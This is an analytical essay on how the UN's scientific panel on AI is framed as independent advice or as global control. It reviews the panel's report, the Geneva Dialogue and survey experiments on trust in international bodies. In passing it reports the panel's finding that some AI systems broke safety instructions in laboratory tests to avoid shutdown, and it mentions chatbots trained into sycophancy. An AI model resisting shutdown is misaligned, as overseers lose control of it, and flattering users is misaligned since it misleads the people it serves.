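Robert Entman, an American communication scholar, gave the best-known definition of framing in *Framing: Toward Clarification of a Fractured Paradigm* (1993). He wrote that to frame is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient". This promotes a particular view of what the problem is, what causes it, who or what deserves blame or praise, and what to do about it. A text need not include all four, and omissions matter as much as what the writer includes.

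| | Advisory framing | Control framing |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | Governments lack reliable, shared knowledge of AI | The UN is gaining power over AI |
| Cause | AI is advancing faster than public understanding of it | Ambitious international officials, and authoritarian states that influence them |
| Moral judgement | A few countries and billionaires should not decide for everyone | Unelected officials should not direct free countries |
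| Remedy | Independent evidence from the Panel, then discussion among governments | Reject global governance and decide nationally |

The Panel is part of the remedy in one framing and part of the problem in the other, so the two sides often fail to address each other's concerns. Evidence that a health ministry in a poor country needs better information about AI doesn't answer the fear that the UN will gain power, and the ministry would still need that information even if UN officials were shown to want more influence.

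Both sides object on moral grounds to a small group making decisions for people who never chose it, but they disagree about which group is the danger. Breitbart's phrase "unelected and unaccountable" would describe the billionaires Guterres is concerned about as well as it describes UN officials, or nearly so.

Each framing also depends on leaving something out. The charge of control makes little sense once a reader knows that the Panel cannot give anyone orders, so people who use the control framing have to leave that out. The advisory framing is accurate about the Panel, but PTI's version left out that Guterres wants governments to agree on common safety measures.

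## What the panel and the Global Dialogue have done

The Panel's Preliminary Report, published on 1 July 2026, contains no instructions to any government or company. Its passages on governance are mostly descriptive, but a few make recommendations, and the co-chairs went further when they presented the report. The Global Dialogue in Geneva the following week produced a non-binding summary by two diplomats. All this is good evidence against C1, the claim that the Panel can direct states or companies. It is much weaker evidence about C3, the forecast of binding global rules, because nobody expected such rules within five months.

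### How the members wrote the report

The members first met in March and had less than four months to work. The co-chairs described their methods to the General Assembly on 19 June, according to the United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), an automatic transcript with obvious errors. In it, Ressa says the members come from 33 countries, but the report lists 37.

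Bengio explained that the Panel chose seven themes and formed a working group for each:

- AI science and where it may be heading
- uses in science, health, education and agriculture
- the economy
- security and the environment
- human rights, information and democracy
- culture, personal autonomy and child safety
- governance and reliability

Members ranked the groups and picked the one where they had the most to offer. A volunteer in each group kept it on schedule but had no extra say. Any member could read another group's drafts or sit in on its meetings, and the whole Panel met online every week.

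In April the members met for three days in Madrid and discussed the report's structure and scope. That meeting led to a smaller editorial group, with at least one volunteer from each working group, to make urgent decisions about the text. Its meetings were open to everyone. Ressa said at the launch that the writing took "about a month and a half", according to the United Nations' automatic transcript.

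The members call the result a "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point. (The disclaimer says "broad, but not unilateral", where "unilateral" presumably means "unanimous".) Ressa told the Assembly that agreement among 40 people pulls a text towards the centre, so governments were getting "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". She may be right, but any member who thought the dangers were exaggerated would also have had to compromise, so the text doesn't necessarily understate them.

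None of the steps Bengio described involved governments. Guterres said at the launch that the assessment was going to every government "this morning", the same day it was released to the public. An AFP reporter asked the co-chairs whether a panel that made no recommendations would fail as the IPCC had in its early decades. Bengio replied that truth gets distorted when people mix it with preferences, and mentioned the "political wrangling" over the IPCC's summary. He said people who had seen that wrangling had advised the Panel to keep science and policy apart.

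This way of working makes it harder for governments hostile to open societies to steer the Panel (C4), since a member who wanted to slant a chapter had to do it in front of 39 others. Each member has also promised, as a UN "expert on mission", not to take instructions from any government. The report's content is better evidence than this promise, which proves little, because Beijing and Moscow are very unlikely to have asked for some of what it includes. The members cite a study of 37 countries in which language models rated those with tighter media control more favourably, and they warn about population-scale surveillance and "authoritarian capture".

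The panel's report contains smaller signs of national interest. A box on open-source AI names GigaChat, a model from the Russian state-controlled bank Sberbank, and a list of forums for discussing AI governance includes Sberbank's conference, AI Journey. Andrei Neznamov, the member Ukraine objected to, works for Sberbank. Whoever suggested them, these entries appear in long lists beside Western and Chinese equivalents and don't change any finding. C4 will face a harder test when a powerful government badly wants a finding removed. This report may not have contained such a finding, because Ressa said that members from different countries found it "remarkably easy" to agree on most issues.

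### Its mandate and findings

In the United Nations text of the report, the members describe their mandate as "strictly scientific" and non-political. Section 4.2 repeats the ban on military subjects and clarifies a point that the General Assembly had left unclear. The mandate excludes chemical and biological weapons when they concern armies, but it covers misuse by private groups. The members list such misuse among the areas where the evidence is too limited for firm conclusions.

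In section 4.3 they promise to take the outcomes of the Global Dialogue into account, and offer to take on "new tasks as set by Member States". That offer fits badly with the view of the Panel as centralised global control, since governments would be setting the Panel's work. But it is a little awkward for the Panel's independence, and it gives governments an opening to widen the mandate at the 2027 review.

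Ressa summed up the findings at the launch: "pace is not slowing, the power is concentrating, and control is not guaranteed". As evidence of the pace, the members cite Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions written to be hard for AI. The top score on it rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. Ressa said the report's numbers ran only through May, which already felt like "a while ago" in this field.

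The United States has 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China has 15%. Private companies produced 91% of the notable AI models of 2025. The panel's members write that no reliable methods exist for controlling highly autonomous systems, and that some systems have broken safety instructions in laboratory tests to avoid being shut down.

The report also covers AI's benefits and uncertain effects. AI has helped to screen more than 600,000 people in India for diabetic eye disease, which prevented blindness because clinics were already there to treat the people it identified. Employment of American workers aged 22 to 25 in jobs exposed to AI has fallen by roughly 15% relative to others, while Danish studies find almost no effect on jobs, hours or wages. A report written as a pretext for global control would probably have included the American figure and left out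 the Danish findings. The members conclude that they can't yet tell from the research what AI will do to the labour market.

### Findings, conditions and recommendations

The General Assembly asked for a non-prescriptive report. The best places to check whether it got one are the last part of the executive summary, on governing AI, and section 3.7, which covers governance in more detail. That part of the summary and the takeaway and key points of section 3.7 together contain 39 sentences on governance, excluding two about the Panel's own work. Such sentences can be findings, which describe how things are; conditional statements, which set out what a goal would take or what follows if nobody acts; or recommendations, which favour a course of action.

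| Type | Executive summary | Section 3.7 | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding | 6 | 18 | "Evaluation methods themselves are underdeveloped" |
| Conditional statement | 6 | 2 | "Closing the digital divide will require new mechanisms" |
| Recommendation | 0 | 7 | "more sustained processes are needed" |

Three of the seven recommendations are about method. One of these is that evaluators "must" test the whole deployed system, not just the model inside it. A fourth recommendation is that a "balanced approach" to governance would combine binding law with voluntary measures. The other three concern dialogue between AI developers, governments and scientists. The members call platforms for this dialogue "critical", want "more sustained processes", and describe a UN-based platform as "one promising option".

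The number of recommendations is a matter of judgement. Counting only sentences with "must" or "need" gives four. Including conditional statements gives 15, and there is a case for including them because hardly any government would reject their goals. For example, "Realizing the full benefits of AI while minimizing its risks requires good governance" is conditional in form, but it works as a recommendation for any government that wants those benefits and lower risks.

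The sentence about a UN platform matters most to the question of centralised control, because a body the UN created is suggesting more work for the UN. According to a box in the same section, bodies like the UN can play "a critical role in coordinating global standards". Both passages slightly support C3. However, the platform would be "complementary" to existing venues, and the members name more than a dozen of them. This counts against C2, the claim that the Panel puts AI under the UN's sole direction.

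Other chapters are less restrained. Section 2.7, on information and persuasion, says that "legal incentives are needed" to make companies build safer systems, and that governance "should" address what makes disinformation profitable. Section 2.6 describes AI agents, systems that act on a user's behalf, as a change that "demands action". On any ordinary reading, the statement about legal incentives is a recommendation to legislate. "Non-prescriptive" is therefore accurate for the executive summary, which is probably the part most ministers will see, but not quite for the report as a whole. This doesn't support C1, since a government can ignore a recommendation as easily as a finding. If anything, such sentences bring the Panel closer to what people normally mean by advice.

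### What the co-chairs asked for in person

At the launch, reporters repeatedly asked the co-chairs for recommendations. An Al Jazeera reporter asked why the Panel had not said whether an international body should examine new models before release. Bengio answered that making recommendations was not the Panel's role, and later said that they would politicise its work and "pollute" its ability to provide evidence. Ressa said that leaving them out made the report usable "in Washington and Beijing and Manila".

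They didn't keep to this entirely. Ressa phrased what she called the report's strongest directional claim as an instruction: "You regulate the persuasion and manipulation machinery itself." Bengio said that most countries could not handle the concentration of AI on their own and that he would let the audience "jump to your own conclusions" about the alternatives. When a Reuters reporter suggested that it would take some kind of broader initiative, he replied, "I didn't say it, but yeah."

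Both co-chairs also made general appeals. Ressa told the General Assembly in June that the window to act was open and said, "That is what we are asking you to do". In ITU's *Global Dialogue addresses AI risks and disparities*, Bengio calls for a "coordinated international and democratic approach". Ressa's appeal is hardly a policy, since it doesn't say how governments should act. Bengio's call for international coordination is more specific, and it puts him at odds with the US government.

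The co-chairs can reasonably say in their defence that scientists may hold political opinions. Bengio said that he, Ressa and many of their colleagues were active in policy debates outside the UN, and at one point Ressa said she was not speaking "as a panel chair". But both appeared on screen as co-chairs at a UN press conference, and few viewers will have kept track of which role they were speaking in.

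UN communications staff made the distinction even harder to see. UNRIC's *AI explained* puts the Panel's findings under the heading "Why does AI need regulation?", which assumes that it does. The members had written that policymakers face an "evidence dilemma" because they may lack good evidence if they act early and may be too late if they wait. A government could accept this argument for deciding under uncertainty and still choose light rules.

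### Disputes over the evidence

The most specific factual complaint is about a sentence in section 2.7, where the members write that there are documented cases of elections "being heavily influenced by AI-generated deepfakes". According to the Sociable's *AI erodes information integrity, weakens shared reality required for public trust* (2026), the sentence links to an opinion piece from the Brennan Center for Justice at New York University, which reports that "no direct, quantifiable impact on election outcomes has been identified".

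If that quotation is accurate, the source does not support the claim. The report is more careful in a later box, which describes two cases. In one, a cloned voice of a sitting head of state was used to tell voters to stay away from a primary. The other is the annulment of Romania's presidential election, which is still in legal dispute. The contested factors there include how far a platform promoted one candidate. Experts disagree about such cases, according to the box. The members should have been as cautious in section 2.7.

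The Sociable, a technology news site hostile to the UN, fully adopts the control framing. Its subheading accuses "unelected globalists" of wanting the same power over information as big technology companies. It also argues that regulating the "machinery" of persuasion would mean that AI could share only what some authority had approved. That doesn't follow, because a rule about how a platform ranks posts, or about chatbots that flatter their users to keep them talking, need not involve anyone approving content. But the site was right that Ressa made a policy recommendation shortly after saying that the Panel made none.

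The report contains at least one other error. According to the executive summary, more than 60% of jobs in 2018 were new "compared to 1945", with no country given. Section 3.3 gives the figure as roughly 60%, the baseline as 1940 and the country as the United States. The error is small, but officials will quote the executive summary, and outside reviewers would probably have caught the mistake. Bengio told the General Assembly only that the Panel might set up a way to consult outside experts in future.

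Tucker and colleagues object more broadly to the Panel's priorities. They ask why the members emphasise the most advanced models and catastrophic risk over the harms that existing systems already do, and note that this emphasis mirrors the research interests of some of the Panel's most prominent members. The question is fair, because the report doesn't explain how the members ranked their topics. The imbalance is less clear, because the executive summary's account of risks covers sexual deepfakes, deaths linked to chatbots and online manipulation before catastrophe, and whole sections deal with children, minority languages and discrimination.

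Tucker and colleagues also think the Panel's members gave too little credit to existing laws, such as the EU's AI Act and China's binding rules on algorithms. They worry that governments will turn to improvised measures if they come to believe no existing framework works. Their example is the American export-control order of June 2026 that made Anthropic disable two models worldwide for 18 days. This criticism is nearly the opposite of the one made by people who see the Panel as centralised global control.

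Two other critics also objected on different grounds from Breitbart. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, finds it "sensible" that the report attributes harm mainly to decisions about design and deployment, but thinks the rest of the report does this too little. The wording sometimes supports his criticism. For instance, the members write that chatbots "have developed sycophancy", when companies trained them in ways that rewarded it. McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It*, accuses the UN of strengthening the companies and countries that already dominate AI.

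### Money and staff

In the report, the secretariat thanks the Panel's four donors for help in kind as well as money, and writes that the Panel could not have done its work without them. Tucker and colleagues point out that a body worried about concentrated wealth and power therefore relies on three rich governments and the Omidyar Network Fund, which they describe as "rooted in technology-sector wealth". They want donors to pay into a common pool, so that no single government's money supports a particular piece of work. (Two connections are worth knowing here. Dignum sat on the advisory body that proposed the Panel, and Tech Policy Press, which published the criticism, has received Omidyar money.)

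The donor list is some evidence against C4, since Germany, Japan and Spain are all democracies, but relying on donors exposes the Panel to pressure from them. In June, its co-chair, Bengio, asked the General Assembly for contributions towards more meetings like the one in Madrid, so an independent panel was seeking money from the governments it informs. A steady budget would remove the need for such requests, but the Assembly would have to vote for it and the United States would presumably object.

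The staff list shows that the UN is closely involved in the Panel's work. Guterres's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, coordinates the secretariat. Nine rapporteurs came from five UN bodies, including UNESCO and the human rights office, which have their own policy positions on AI. Three people from the United Nations University helped with editing and drafting, and on substance they answered only to the Panel. That arrangement is part of the firewall that Tucker and colleagues asked for. The report doesn't explain what the rapporteurs did or whom they answered to, though a sentence on this would be easy to add.

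### The Global Dialogue in Geneva

The first Global Dialogue took place on 6 and 7 July. Delegations from 163 countries took part, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* gives the same figure, along with more than 3,000 participants and over 60 ministers. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), reports more than 170 countries and over 4,200 people. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that all 193 member states took part, but this may be the number invited. The organisers' figure of 163 is probably the safest.

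The United States attended the forum despite having called it an overreach, but didn't send anyone very senior. Tanner and colleagues describe this as participation at working level. They report that Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office, spoke about adoption, economic growth and the protection of liberty. Roberto Viola of the European Commission, speaking for the EU, wanted policy to rest on independent science that governments could trust, and cautioned against a "race to the bottom".

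The organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions before the meeting. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. This is some of the better evidence against C3, because only governments can agree to binding rules, and they most wanted the UN's help with building capacity.

Some people in Geneva had larger ambitions. Rein Tammsaar, the Estonian ambassador who co-chaired the Dialogue with Egriselda López of El Salvador, hoped the two-day discussion would spark "AI's San Francisco moment", according to ITU, a reference to the city where governments signed the UN Charter in 1945. CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue* describes how civil society groups asked the co-chairs to put "red lines" in their summary, including prohibitions on biometric mass surveillance, social scoring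 and manipulative AI design.

The Co-Chairs' Summary is much milder. UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, from the UN's digital office, lists the four areas where López and Tammsaar saw "emerging convergence":

- AI holds great promise for development, provided that people weigh the risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Gaps in computing power, data and skills still determine which countries benefit, so poorer countries need investment and cooperation.
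- Human rights, and the protection of children above all, matter at every stage of an AI system's life.
- No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN offers a "distinctive convening platform" for working together.

None of the four points sets a red line. The summary can't bind anyone, because it is two ambassadors' account of what they heard, and even a General Assembly resolution could not impose AI rules on states. The fourth point, that no institution can govern AI alone, directly contradicts C2, since a UN that claimed sole direction of AI would not publish it. At the launch, Ressa had said that "the prescribing happens next week in Geneva", but judging by these four points, very little prescribing happened there.

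Participants at a private forum on 23 July, which Tanner and colleagues summarise without naming speakers, disagreed about how much the meeting had achieved. Several were fairly positive and thought the Panel's report had given the UN an account of AI that went beyond capacity-building to cover safety and security. Others found the discussion in Geneva abstract and could not see where it would lead. If the first group is right, the Panel has already had some influence on what the UN talks about, as people who believe C3 would expect to see first.

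In Shanghai later in July, 29 countries signed an agreement to set up a competitor to the UN's AI bodies, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in 2025. This makes C2 even less plausible. It also changes C4 somewhat, since China will have its own AI body, where it won't have to win over a panel of scientists from 37 countries. China may still try to influence both the panel and the new organization.

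The second Dialogue will be in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Its co-chairs are Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of South Korea, and the Panel's first full annual report will inform it. The members also planned thematic briefs on subjects such as the environment, child safety, and which governance instruments work. The rule against prescription will be harder to follow in the brief on governance instruments than it was in the Preliminary Report, because if the members find that one kind of law protects people and another doesn't, they will in effect be recommending the first.

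## What experiments and surveys show about such framings

How the Panel is described probably has a small effect on how much people trust it. In the main experiment on other international organisations, one short message of praise or criticism moved average confidence by about a quarter of a point on a 0-to-10 scale. Existing loyalties seem to matter more, at least in the United States, where Democrats rate the UN far higher than Republicans do. None of this research shows whether either framing is accurate, since people can be persuaded by a false description.

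### Praise, criticism and who is speaking

The main experiment is by Lisa Dellmuth and Jonas Tallberg, political scientists at Stockholm University. For *Elite Communication and the Popular Legitimacy of International Organizations*, the polling company YouGov surveyed 9,673 people in Germany, Britain and the United States in January 2015. Some, chosen at random, read a short statement about an international organisation, which came from national governments, civil society groups or the organisation itself. The statement praised or criticised either how democratic the organisation was or how well it solved problems. A control group read no statement. Everyone then rated their confidence in the organisation from 0 to 10.

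Praise raised confidence by 0.240 points on average, and criticism lowered it by 0.277. Dellmuth and Tallberg conclude that critics of international organisations have the easier task, but their evidence for this is thin because the two effects differ by only 0.037 points. Their significance test shows that people who read praise ended up more confident than people who read criticism, but it doesn't show that criticism had the larger effect. When the speaker was a government or a civil society group, praise had the larger effect. Criticism had the larger effect overall because organisations' praise of themselves had no clear effect, while admitting faults lowered confidence in them.

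The results for the UN alone show how much the speaker matters. "No clear effect" here means the difference from the control group could easily be due to chance.

| Speaker | Praise of the UN | Criticism of the UN |
|---|---|---|
| Civil society groups | Raised confidence | Lowered confidence |
| National governments | Raised confidence | No clear effect |
| The UN itself | No clear effect | Lowered confidence |

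If people react to the Panel as they did to the UN, Guterres will do little to raise confidence in it by calling it independent, and praise from Mexico's government will do more. Across all the organisations in the study, criticism by governments lowered confidence only among people who identified with a party in government, and the effect grew with their trust in that government. If the same holds for the Panel, the US objections would mostly persuade Americans who already support the Trump administration.

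Dellmuth and Tallberg found that complaints about procedure and results were equally damaging. Breitbart's "unelected and unaccountable" is a complaint about procedure, so it should do roughly as much damage as a claim that the Panel's reports are useless. But they did not test news sites as speakers, and a reader who trusts Breitbart may react more strongly to its criticism than to an unnamed government's.

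A larger and more recent experiment is more encouraging for the UN. For *Effects of Self-Legitimation and Delegitimation on Public Attitudes toward International Organizations*, Ghassim (2024) surveyed more than 32,000 people in ten countries in 2021 about the UN, the World Bank and the World Health Organization. The countries included Australia, France, Egypt, Indonesia and Kenya, but not the United States. Government criticism and citizen protests had limited effects that varied by organisation. The organisations' own statements did not raise support by themselves, but they generally cancelled out the effects of the criticism.

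Both studies find that self-praise does little. Ghassim also finds that replying to critics can work, so denials like the UN technology envoy's, who called talk of UN regulation "a misrepresentation", may be more useful than they look. But the strongest official criticism comes from a government whose citizens Ghassim did not survey. His choice of countries does help meet Dellmuth and Tallberg's call, in their review *Public opinion and international organizations* (2025), for more comparisons beyond the West.

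Experiments like these assign messages at random, so they can show that the message caused the difference in confidence. They are poor guides to how long the difference lasts. In the 2015 survey, people gave their rating right after reading a statement, before they could forget it or hear a reply. Outside a survey, people also choose their news, so many who read that the UN wants to control AI will already have believed it.

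### Limited, some or extensive power

*Effects of Institutional Legitimation in International Organizations on Popular Legitimacy* (2022), also by Dellmuth and Tallberg, reports the closest existing test of "advice" against "control". In May 2019, 2,048 Americans and 2,044 Germans compared pairs of invented organisations and rated their confidence in each from 1 to 9. The researchers varied several features at random to estimate each one's effect separately. One feature was whether the organisation had "limited", "some" or "extensive" power over member countries.

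Changing "limited" power to "extensive" power lowered confidence by 0.221 points in the United States and 0.182 in Germany. Changing it to "some power" had no effect. If that holds for the Panel, the control framing reduces its support somewhat, but UN officials could admit, without losing much support, that its reports may influence policy. They might even be able to say openly that Guterres wants common safety rules. But "some power" is vague, so each respondent may have imagined something different.

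Other features mattered more than power:

| Change in the description | Effect in the US | Effect in Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Power over members: limited to extensive | −0.221 | −0.182 |
| Decision-making: confidential to public | About +0.457 | About +0.457 |
| Who has a say: only powerful countries to citizens | +0.554 | +0.634 |
| Problems solved: few important ones to most | +0.293 | +0.393 |

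The effect of openness is about twice that of extensive power. Lovelace's complaint about the "non-transparent way" Guterres chose the members may therefore hurt the Panel more than the claim that it controls anyone.

These estimates come only from respondents who passed an attention check, 66% of the Americans and 54% of the Germans. Fewer effects were clear in the full sample. Dellmuth and Tallberg also cite an earlier experiment on environmental governance, in which shifting authority from the national to the global level did not significantly change how legitimate people found the arrangement. The penalty for power is therefore small and not entirely reliable. The lowest level in their own experiment was "limited power", which is still more than the Panel has over any country.

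### American parties and the climate comparison

In the same 2019 survey, Democrats rated the UN 2.8 points higher than Republicans did on an 11-point scale of how effective and democratic it was. Dellmuth and Tallberg (2023) then tested in *Communication by Domestic Elites* whether the parties' positions could shift people's views further. Respondents read about a proposal to cap the number of refugees their country accepts under the UN's Refugee Convention. The control group read only the facts, while the others also read the main argument on each side and were told which party in Congress took each side.

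Confidence in the UN rose by about half a point among Democrats who learned their party's position. That is a sizeable effect for a few sentences, but less than a fifth of the existing gap between the parties. There were hardly any effects in Germany, where the two main parties were governing together. In the *Conclusion* (2023) of the same book, Dellmuth and Tallberg report that the American effects were mainly among Democrats, and that messages were less effective for organisations the public had argued about for years, such as the EU.

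That last finding could work either way for the Panel. Few people probably had a settled opinion of a body that first met in March 2026, so an early description might have a lasting effect. But the Panel belongs to the UN, and most American partisans already have a view of the UN, so Republicans may distrust a "UN panel" even without reading Breitbart's description of it.

Comparing the Panel to the IPCC adds a second partisan cue. In the experiment with invented organisations, Americans had 0.309 points less confidence in one that worked to "combat climate change" than in one that worked for peace and security. This drop was larger than the one for extensive power. Analysing the parties separately, Dellmuth and Tallberg found that a climate mandate lowered confidence among Republicans, and they report no matching gain among Democrats. Calling the Panel an "IPCC for AI" may therefore lower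 confidence in it among Republicans without raising it among other Americans.

This evidence is indirect because it concerns an imaginary organisation with a mandate to combat climate change, whereas the IPCC assesses research. A survey question about trust in the IPCC or in climate scientists, broken down by party, would better show how many Americans the comparison could put off. Testing whether that distrust carries over to AI would take an experiment in which only some people read the comparison. The comparison may also help in countries where climate science is less partisan. There is slight evidence of this in Germany, where a climate mandate had no significant effect on confidence.

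### Who people want to govern AI

The best recent survey on national and international control of AI is in Lundgren and Tallberg's *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In December 2025, they showed pairs of invented proposals to 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Each proposal included the sentence "The proposed regulation would regulate AI at the [national/international] level". The proposals also differed in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, and in whether governments or technology firms would develop the rules.

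On average, people preferred international to national regulation by only about 3 percentage points, but safety to innovation by 12. Respondents in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and Britain chose international regulation more often, Chinese respondents preferred national regulation, and Americans had no clear preference. The American result is therefore little evidence of public support for either Kratsios's view that AI governance "must be local" or Guterres's case for global rules.

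People's views on sovereignty did make a difference. Survey respondents who agreed that their country should work with others on global problems "even if this reduces" its national sovereignty had a stronger preference for international regulation. Respondents' preference for international regulation was strongest for AI in warfare, which the General Assembly excluded from the Panel's work.

Lundgren and Tallberg did not name the UN in the proposals, so someone who likes "international" regulation may be thinking of a treaty among allies. *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a survey of 2,000 Americans, did include the UN among the bodies that might manage AI. The UN ranked level with the federal and state governments and ahead of Facebook. The survey predates ChatGPT, so it is weak evidence of what Americans think now.

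Three American polls from the autumn of 2026 found strong support for controlling AI, though each described that control differently. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 66% wanted more regulation and 12% wanted less. Support was 74% among Democrats and 61% among Republicans, a much smaller partisan gap than the one over the UN. A Harris poll for a Harvard research centre, reported in MediaPost's *Poll* (2026), found that 74% of voters wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies.

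| Poll | What people supported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Navigator Research | More regulation of AI | 66% |
| Harris, reported by MediaPost | Regulation by a bipartisan government agency | 74% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Independent safety standards for AI companies | 86% |

The polls in the table asked different people different questions, so the table does not prove that people like "standards" better than "regulation". Someone who thinks the present amount of regulation is about right would not ask for more, but might well support a safety standard. The headline results also do not cover a body that would only "advise" on AI or "oversee" it, so they cannot show how support would change with the verb. A pollster could test this by asking three random samples whether a UN panel should "advise" on, "oversee" or "regulate" AI, using a different verb for each sample.

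Navigator Research found that Americans most trust independent experts outside government and the AI industry to regulate AI, which is the finding most relevant to the Panel. Most of the Panel's members roughly fit that description. However, respondents were choosing a regulator, and the Panel cannot regulate. If respondents meant what they said, quite a few Americans might object less to experts having power over AI than to the UN having appointed them.

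### Testing the two descriptions directly

None of these studies tested the two descriptions of the Panel on the public. Other studies may have, but for now the effect of calling it "independent scientific advice" rather than "centralised global control" is inferred from research on other organisations.

It would not be hard to test these framings directly. Participants would be randomly assigned to three groups. One would read that the Panel gives governments independent scientific advice, another would read that it brings AI under central UN control, and a control group would see only its name and size. Some versions would attribute the description to Guterres, others to the US government or a news site. Adding the IPCC comparison to half of the versions would show whether it raises or lowers support for the Panel, and among which party's voters.

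The researchers would need to ask afterwards both how much confidence people have in the Panel and whether they think it can give orders to governments or companies. Someone might read the control framing, correctly conclude that the Panel has no such power, and still dislike it because it belongs to the UN. Someone else might wrongly believe that it can give orders and be pleased. If the researchers asked only about confidence, they would think the first person was misled and the second was well informed.
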